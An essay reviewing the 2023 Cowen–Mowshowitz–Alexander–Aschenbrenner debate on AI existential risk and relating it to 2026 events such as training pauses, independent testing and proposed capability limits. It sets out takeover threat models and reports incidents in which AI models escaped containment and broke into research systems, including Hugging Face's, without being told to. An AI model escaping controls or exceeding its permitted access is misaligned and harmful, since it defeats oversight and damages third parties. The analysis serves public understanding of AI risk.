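Mowshowitz went through the essay passage by passage in *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). He agreed with Cowen about almost every other technology. He thought the printing press and nearly every other invention of the past 10,000 years had been good, and that most of the technologies society has suppressed would have been good too. He wanted more economic growth and less regulation. He even expected "great and positive things" from GPT-4, including the new plug-ins that connected it to other services, and considered its direct risks fully acceptable, "except for the risk of what comes after".

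He worried about an AI that passes some threshold of intelligence and stops being only a tool. He asked what happens by default if people create something smarter and faster than themselves that can also copy itself. He argued that somebody will give it a goal, because people were already turning GPT into agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. As he had argued in February, power helps with almost any goal, so a system able to take control of the future will do so. He thought that a future arranged around that goal will contain nothing people value unless something goes very right. He did not think the system would necessarily have to improve itself first.

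Mowshowitz answered Cowen's claim that every specific scenario is unlikely by arguing that many different sequences of events could lead to extinction. He compared his forecast about AI to one that someone might have made when people first mastered fire. That person could not have foreseen steam engines, but could have guessed that humans would multiply, dominate the Earth and destroy more and more of what other animals value. Mowshowitz therefore thought that refuting one detailed story of doom would not change his forecast much.

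He also denied Cowen's claim that people like him fail to see how everything holds together and then conclude that it will all blow up. In his view, things people value have usually won out over destruction because human intelligence, rather than tools, directed events, and a powerful AI would change that.

Mowshowitz's argument depends heavily on the phrase "by default". It was already easy in 2023 to support the claim that people will give AI systems goals, but not the claim that such a system will be able to take control, which he mostly asserted. He didn't discuss whether many AI systems with different owners might keep one another in check. He said there were many complicated reasons why a takeover would be hard to prevent, but that they were beyond the scope of his reply. This gives readers who don't already accept those reasons little cause to believe that a takeover would happen by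 default.

*Further or Alternatively* argued from experience for the opposite default. Computers had become vastly better at chess, drawing and conversation without ever resisting being switched off, and when Bing Chat misbehaved, Microsoft simply stopped it. This was reasonable evidence about the programs of March 2023, but weaker evidence about the systems that worried Mowshowitz, because he expected the safety measures that worked on existing programs to fail suddenly once AI became powerful enough.

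Some commenters on LessWrong thought the default outcome would depend on how people trained the systems. One argued that a model trained on fixed batches of data has no control over what it learns, and so has no incentive to manipulate people. This commenter put the chance of doom between 0.1 and 10 per cent. Another replied that future gains might come from letting models practise on open-ended problems, and that this would not be safe in the same way.

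Mowshowitz's second argument started from Cowen's own agnosticism. If we really know nothing about the future, he wrote, we should consider all the possible arrangements of matter, or all the possible minds and their values, and most of those are worthless from a human point of view. Like the starship list, this argument gives every possibility an equal share. But companies train AI systems on human writing and adjust them until people like the results, rather than picking them at random from all possible minds. That may not be enough to make a powerful system safe, but it means we can't work out how likely a bad one is by counting possible minds.

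At the end of the reply Mowshowitz listed five disagreements with Cowen.

| Question | Cowen | Mowshowitz |
|---|---|---|
| How likely are particular disaster scenarios, such as an AI that improves itself and wins before anyone notices? | Distant, like every other specific future | Much more likely than that, though his worry does not depend on them |
| How many of the other possible outcomes are bad? | He presumes that things mostly work out (as Mowshowitz reads him) | Most of them, once AI is powerful enough |
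| Can anyone make useful predictions beyond the short term? | No | Yes, and changing the outcome is difficult but not impossible |
| Is going ahead already settled? | Yes, and China would not stop | Progress will continue, but people may be able to slow it or agree on limits |
| Have Americans been living outside history? | Yes, for most people's whole lives | Not entirely, given the internet, rapid cultural change and Covid |

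The second disagreement matters most to Mowshowitz's case, because he could be wrong about every particular scenario and still expect disaster if most outcomes are bad. The fifth matters least, since he agreed that nothing in recent experience had prepared people for AI.

In his aeroplane analogy, Cowen had said that staying on the ground was not an option. Mowshowitz replied that he would not board a plane even if he were 90 per cent confident that it would land safely. If somebody told him that he would have to fly eventually, he would work on building a better plane. He accepted that AI would keep advancing and had no hope of preventing GPT-5, but he did not think that having to fly one day was a reason to leave today in this plane.

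This argument works if people can choose when to take the risk. Cowen worried that another country would build AGI first and expose everyone to it. Mowshowitz therefore offered hypothetical odds for a race with China, while saying that he did not endorse them. In one case, humanity has a 50 per cent chance of dying if America builds AGI quickly and a 75 per cent chance if China builds it. In the other, the risk is 50 per cent either way, but a Chinese victory leaves the survivors under a totalitarian government.

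If those were the only choices, America should build AGI first. On the first set of odds, that would raise humanity's chance of survival from 25 to 50 per cent. Mowshowitz granted there might be no way out of the dilemma, and people might then have to do "the most dangerous thing that has ever been done". But he insisted they should not treat the 50 per cent as undefined and therefore almost zero.

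The same odds could also justify a delay. Suppose, to extend his example, that a year of safety work would cut the American risk from 50 to 30 per cent but give China some chance of getting there first. If America was otherwise certain to win, the delay would reduce the overall risk as long as China's chance stayed below about 44 per cent. If the work made less difference to safety, China's chance would have to be lower. So even if a Chinese AGI would be worse, how fast America should go also depends on how much safer the extra time would make an American one.

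Mowshowitz thought the choice was probably less stark than this. He doubted that China could make real progress except by imitation, and he thought that declaring an agreement impossible would only make the race faster and less safe. He offered little evidence for either view. He also never said where the threshold lies between GPT-4, which he welcomed, and the AI he feared, though anyone who wants to build only the first needs to know when they are getting close to the second.

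### Cowen's complaint

Cowen answered Alexander on 30 March in Marginal Revolution's *Thursday assorted links* (2023). He called himself a big fan, but said the reply was "a gross misrepresentation of what I wrote". According to Cowen, Alexander had ignored his point that all this was happening anyway, had not engaged with historical reasoning, Hayek or Knightian uncertainty, and had left out "the all-critical China argument".

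Cowen was right about China and about AI happening anyway. Alexander quoted a good deal of the essay, but he jumped from the passage on distant possibilities to "So we should take the plunge", skipping five paragraphs that included the aeroplane, the end of stasis, the benefits of AI and the rivalry with China. He also left out the paragraph in which Cowen supported work on alignment. These omissions make "Therefore, it'll be fine" look like Cowen's whole case, but Cowen had predicted a lot of harm and argued that people could not avoid the upheaval by refusing AI. Alexander came closest to addressing whether anyone could stop AI when he joked at the end that American society is so good at strangling innovation that its obstructionists and overactive regulators might finally save the world.

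Some of Cowen's other complaints are less fair. His essay had discussed "radical uncertainty" but had not mentioned Knight. He also accused Alexander of ignoring the idea that people can't make AI safer until they see more of the progress, but that idea was not in the essay. Alexander did use history, in his counts of inventions and successor species, though Cowen seems to have wanted a broader judgement about how societies behave.

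Cowen also gave more reasons for thinking that nobody would stop AI. He said GPTs were already popular and cheap to run, businesses and armed forces had uses for them, and there was "remarkably little panic about AGI in DC". He thought the CHIPS Act, the US law supporting domestic chipmaking, was unlikely to change what China could do in the medium term. These are reasons to doubt that a halt would work, but they don't answer Alexander's objection. Alexander wrote a further response, and a few days later, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 270*, he sent readers back to the original essay because part of the argument was now about whether he had misunderstood it.

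Leopold Aschenbrenner later reported in *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk* that Cowen thought neither Alexander nor Mowshowitz had applied historical analysis or addressed the China argument. Cowen had named only Alexander when he made this complaint in his list of links. The complaint does not fit Mowshowitz, who discussed fire, the printing press, the Industrial Revolution and Covid, and gave China several paragraphs.

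Mowshowitz's historical support is fairly thin. He cited GPT-4 as his authority for arguing that the printing press changed life so gradually that most Europeans could have ignored it until the Reformation, and that no earlier upheaval had been as fast and as large as March 2020.

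## Where they disagree, and what has happened since

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI, debated Cowen at an Emergent Ventures conference before writing his reply. He expected the good from AI to outweigh the bad, wanted America to stay ahead of China, and thought a six-month pause in 2023 would achieve little. But he disagreed with Cowen about whether anyone can foresee the dangers, which part of history to learn from, and what people can do besides going ahead with AI.

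### Can anyone predict where AI leads?

Cowen thought nobody could foresee AI's longer-term results, while his critics thought people could foresee enough to act on. Aschenbrenner pointed to Cowen's record. A year earlier, Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run a large effective altruist foundation, had said AGI could come soon. Cowen replied that such forecasts made his head hurt and, by Aschenbrenner's account, that nobody could make them. He changed his mind after AI advanced quickly. Aschenbrenner wrote "I've heard that before" when Cowen called existential risk unforeseeable too.

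Aschenbrenner added that the people who had foreseen the progress were worried about controlling the resulting systems. He named Sam Altman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, along with Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan. Amodei and Kaplan had worked on GPT-3, then left to help found Anthropic because they thought OpenAI was doing too little about safety. Many forecasters he knew had also bet on their views by buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia when the price was far lower.

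This is a good reason to trust these people about what AI will be able to do, but a weaker one to trust them about catastrophe. People forecasting AI's capabilities could extrapolate from past progress, because language models had improved in a regular way as their makers added data and computing power. There is no similar trend from which to forecast a loss of control of AI. Even people who agreed about AI's progress disagreed widely about the danger. Aschenbrenner put the chance of an existential catastrophe at about 5 per cent over twenty years, while Alexander put the chance of extinction at 33 per cent, with no time limit.

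Cowen also made forecasts with deadlines. In the interview that Book Haven excerpted, given before GPT-4 came out, he expected everyone to have a tutor in virtually every subject within a year. That forecast came true in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, which could explain most subjects. His guess that AI would do half of all coding within two years is harder to check because nobody counts all the world's code. In the same interview he dismissed the doom scenario, partly on the grounds that AI did not think and could not act on the physical world in the way the scenario required. That argument was about the programs of the day and would weaken as they changed.

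Alexander has since helped to write a much more detailed forecast, *AI 2027*, which he published in April 2025 with the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and three others. It is a story about how AI might develop over the next few years. In the story, AI assistants make the leading company's research on algorithms 50 per cent faster by early 2026. AI surpasses the best human programmers in early 2027 and is better than people at nearly everything by about the end of that year. In one of the story's two endings, AI kills almost everyone. Alexander's own best guess was that all this would take longer.

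Most of *AI 2027* is still in the future, so only its opening can be checked. It was right about the direction. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, AI systems have begun to automate more of the work of building their successors. The 50 per cent figure is harder to check. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR and Anthropic's own researchers, who had seen that evidence, were very unsure how to interpret it.

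Anyone who extended the earlier trend would also have underestimated the pace of progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* tracks the best score on an index that combines many tests. That score grew about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than in the two years before. Around then, companies began to rely more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers.

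Small changes in the assumed pace greatly change forecasts of this kind. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, from the blog Forecasting AI Futures, considers what would happen if the length of task that AI can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need, doubled every month after Anthropic announced its Mythos Preview model in April 2026. Seven doublings from 87 hours would give 11,136 hours, or more than five years of full-time work, by the end of 2026. The blog's author thought this unlikely but not impossible. Cowen's agnosticism is more convincing about the timing of AI progress than about its direction.

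The absence of a catastrophe so far is very weak evidence about the risk. If Aschenbrenner's 5 per cent were spread evenly over twenty years, he would have expected a 99 per cent chance of reaching December 2026 safely. People who think the danger will come mostly with AGI would have expected an even lower risk over that period.

The smaller failures of 2026 are more informative. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes an internal test of its models' hacking ability, for which the company had reduced their safeguards. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. This supports one step in Mowshowitz's argument, that a capable system pursuing a goal may break through limits its makers set. It doesn't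 show that such a system would try to take control of the future, or that it could.

Forecasts like *AI 2027* will settle much of the argument about capability as their dates pass. Waiting for a catastrophe is too dangerous a way to settle the argument about it, but people can forecast the steps that would come before one, such as more frequent escapes from test environments as models improve. If the pessimists forecast these steps better than people who expect AI to behave like ordinary software, Cowen will have a reason to take the pessimists' longer-term forecasts more seriously.

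### Which history is the right guide?

Cowen compared AI to the printing press, which he thought people were right to accept without knowing where it would lead. His critics thought he had chosen the wrong comparison or misread the recent past.

Bill Benzon objected to the idea that the printing press created modern thought. In *Stop it! The printing press did not create the Enlightenment* (2023), published on his blog New Savanna, he argued that the press spread ideas but did not produce them. He and the linguist David Hays had given the larger role to calculation with Arabic numerals, which reached Europe early in the thirteenth century. Anyone who follows the rules of written arithmetic correctly gets the same answer, however clever they are. Benzon and Hays thought that this taught Europeans to see numbers as a system independent of the person calculating. In their view, this idea and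 the machines Europeans were building together suggested that nature might also work like a machine, whose workings different observers could check by experiment.

Cowen's argument can still hold if this is right. He needed only a technology with enormous effects that nobody foresaw, and spreading ideas more cheaply could have had such effects without creating the ideas. Benzon also cited an answer from ChatGPT that credited the press with spreading knowledge, but this is poor evidence because ChatGPT could produce a fluent account of almost any theory. He complained too that crediting machines with ideas encourages people to feel like "victims of the inevitable march of technology". This is a fair criticism of Cowen's essay, which treated the plunge as already taken. People chose what to print, and states and churches had some success in restricting it.

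Smith objected that radical technological change was already under way, but gave no examples. Whether he was right depends on what counts as radical. The slowdown in productivity growth after 1973 favours Cowen's view, but smartphones and social media changed how people spend their days within a few years, as Smith's view would suggest. If Smith is right, people can learn from a recent example instead of going back to 1450.

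Aschenbrenner accepted Cowen's demand for historical reasoning and chose nuclear weapons as his example. He asked readers to imagine what somebody could do with 100 million of the world's smartest researchers, such as design a biological weapon. He therefore expected AGI to be the most powerful weapon ever made. He concluded from the Cold War that America had to both stay ahead of its totalitarian rival and prevent accidents. He wrote that stray geese had once nearly set off America's nuclear early-warning systems and, through them, a launch. A government needs to be sure that such weapons will do only what it orders, and Aschenbrenner pointed out that nobody yet knew how to be sure of this with AGI.

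This comparison is a better answer to Cowen than a detailed story of doom, because it doesn't require anyone to predict which accident will happen. Aschenbrenner agreed that no specific scenario deserved much weight, but engineers build safeguards for missiles without knowing what will go wrong. Cowen had already accepted part of the point in February 2023, when he said he would not put an AI in charge of nuclear weapons. The comparison is imperfect because a warhead has no plans of its own. Aschenbrenner suggested a closer parallel in a footnote, in which aliens have passed a test to become nuclear controllers but nobody has good reason to trust them.

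The two histories are mostly useful for different questions. The printing press may be a good guide to what happens when people use a powerful tool in ways nobody planned, including at work and in politics. It is little help with a tool that acts against its operator's instructions, because printing presses didn't do that. Which comparison is better therefore depends on whether AI systems stay under their operators' control as they become more capable. The Hugging Face break-in is a reason to give the nuclear comparison more weight than it seemed to deserve in 2023.

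### Could anyone slow it down?

Cowen thought the only alternative to going ahead was a stasis that was ending anyway. Aschenbrenner thought there were many ways to go ahead. He compared the choice to the one in the Covid pandemic, when some people wanted endless lockdowns and others wanted to let the virus spread, but vaccines were better than either. He proposed a similar effort for alignment, with the best researchers and billions of dollars. Under his proposal, companies would also let independent testers examine each powerful new model. If the testers found that the model could cause a catastrophe, for instance by helping to build a biological weapon or by copying itself and surviving on the internet, the company would not release it until it passed safety checks.

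He had practical objections to stopping altogether. He thought companies would use a six-month pause to prepare larger training runs to start as soon as it ended, while too few people were working on alignment to make good use of the time. He also doubted that a treaty would hold. When the United States and the Soviet Union cut their nuclear arsenals, each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. But powerful AI models were getting easier to build each year, so if the leading companies stopped, somebody else could soon overtake them. He allowed that a pause might make sense later if testers found credible evidence of imminent danger.

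In 2026 OpenAI paused training twice, both times after its own models got out of control. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported the first pause in August, after the Hugging Face break-in. The company also said automated monitors would alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and staff would then have another 30 minutes to confirm that it was a false alarm or stop the run. On 20 September a research model escaped from a restricted training environment, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models until 1 October. It now runs its most advanced training without live internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

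These pauses show that a company can stop briefly without waiting for its rivals or China. They also support an idea Cowen raised in his answer to Alexander, that people learn to make AI safer by seeing more of it, since OpenAI tightened its rules after things had gone wrong. But a pause of two weeks or less is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than giving up its lead. Anthropic did not follow OpenAI in August, arguing that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that neither company was stopping, although all the leading companies had signed a letter about "pacing" AI.

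In November OpenAI proposed something more lasting. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman called it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but also wanted limits on how much smarter than people superintelligence may become. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would have to put safeguards in place before each step up. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, which Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) describes as a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text.

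A model's loss on a word is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that word before seeing it. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the average loss. A model with a perplexity of 10 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, and a lower figure is better. Under Pachocki's plan, companies would commit not to go below a given loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Mowshowitz, who had argued in 2023 that people might be able to agree on limits, called the measure "a good candidate" in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

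Kaplan, one of the people Aschenbrenner had named as both foreseeing AI's progress and worrying about it, replied for Anthropic on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but found three faults with using loss as a limit. Loss measures only the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text, and misses what reinforcement learning adds. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on the article, includes his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but Anthropic scored their overall ability at 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so the limit would have stopped the weaker model first.

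Kaplan's other two objections concern how companies would respond. A company could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model remained just as capable, or shift effort into reinforcement learning, which he thought more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. He wanted to track loss alongside a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These disagreements are about how to set a limit rather than whether to have one, which makes them very different from the choice between stasis and the plunge. So far, the companies have only exchanged proposals.

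Independent testing has come closer to what Aschenbrenner wanted. He had suggested ARC Evals, which later became METR, as a tester. In November 2026 OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR and three other organisations would work inside the company. But as METR's redacted report on Anthropic shows, outsiders may learn the testers' conclusions without being able to check the evidence.

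None of this shows much about whether governments could agree. The best recent evidence comes from a dispute over distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. In July, American officials complained to Chinese regulators in Chengdu that some distillation could amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against theft, but made no concrete commitments, according to a Reuters report carried in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Later that month, China's commerce ministry said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models too, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026).

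So Cowen's short-term prediction that governments would not agree looks right so far. But the Chengdu talks are only indirect evidence, because they were about intellectual property rather than limits on dangerous AI, where the two sides might have more interests in common.

Distillation also matters to Cowen's argument that China would carry on if America slowed down. A US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. If so, an American slowdown would also slow the companies copying American models, and America would lose less of its lead than Cowen feared. But two people familiar with Chinese developers said that engineering, algorithms, data and model design also mattered. To the extent that they did, Chinese companies could keep advancing on their own.

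Companies could show that voluntary limits work by keeping to one when it is expensive and a rival is close behind. Governments face a harder test. America and China would have to accept limits on AI and a way to check compliance, and the agreement would then have to survive an attempt to cheat.

### Cowen in 2026

Cowen still thinks people cannot see where AI is leading and should go ahead anyway. His favourite comparison is now the Industrial Revolution, a few centuries later than his previous one. In a podcast excerpted on Marginal Revolution in early 2026, he said that many people in its early years understood that they would become richer, but none foresaw the second Industrial Revolution, around the 1880s, when growth based on fossil fuels took off. He expects AI to have a similar second phase. "It will be wonderful for us," he said, but we would be terrified if somebody described it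 now.

He has also kept the premise that Smith rejected. At a conference in New York in May, he said that nobody in the room was old enough to have lived through a radical technological revolution (Lichtenberg 2026, *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age*). His grandmother, born in 1905, had seen cars, aeroplanes, radio and television arrive. He expected that lawyers, consultants and finance partners would lose status and that charisma would matter more, much as he had in December 2022.

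Cowen expects AI to raise American growth only modestly, from 2 to 2.5 per cent a year, because slow sectors such as government, universities and healthcare make up 40 to 50 per cent of the economy. After fifty years, the extra growth would make the country about 28 per cent richer than otherwise. But postponing that gain by a year would leave the economy only about half a per cent smaller, a small loss if the delay noticeably reduced the risk of a catastrophe. Cowen could reply that AI will also lengthen lives, and that America cannot make the rest of the world wait.

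His worries are now mostly about politics. In February he said on EconTalk (2026) that his biggest worry was AI changing how countries are governed in ways that are hard to predict, and possibly for the worse. He said economists have decent models of prices and trade, but nobody has good models of politics. He imagined a consulting partner on $1.4 million a year having to move to Houston and work for an energy company for $300,000. He did not think this would be a disaster, but he said such people have a lot of political influence and would hate it.

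Cowen has also found a role for the state. In May 2023 he had called on people worried about AI to make a more convincing case, according to EconTalk's *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He still trusts private companies with strong AI more than he trusts any government. But in the Marginal Revolution post "A simple model of AI governance", he predicted that a federal government that felt it had no control would "lunge and take over the whole thing". He therefore wants officials to have some control, but not too much, and to interfere permanently in ways that do some good for safety, though his main aim is to keep the state from seizing AI.

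He thought America already had something like this. In a Free Press column from the same period, he described how the big AI companies kept national security officials informed, knowing that anything alarming could bring formal regulation. He thought this had worked fairly well but could not last, and that a public quarrel between Anthropic and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had already weakened it. He argued that formal laws would have become outdated too quickly, because in 2024 few outsiders worried much about autonomous AI agents, which had since become the main concern. Mowshowitz had warned in his March 2023 reply to Cowen that people were already turning GPT into agents.

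Cowen has become less enthusiastic about the argument from China, which he had called "all-critical" when he complained about Alexander's reply. In the podcast he predicted that politicians would push AI through for short-sighted reasons, such as the need to outpace China. He added that this reason "might even be true".
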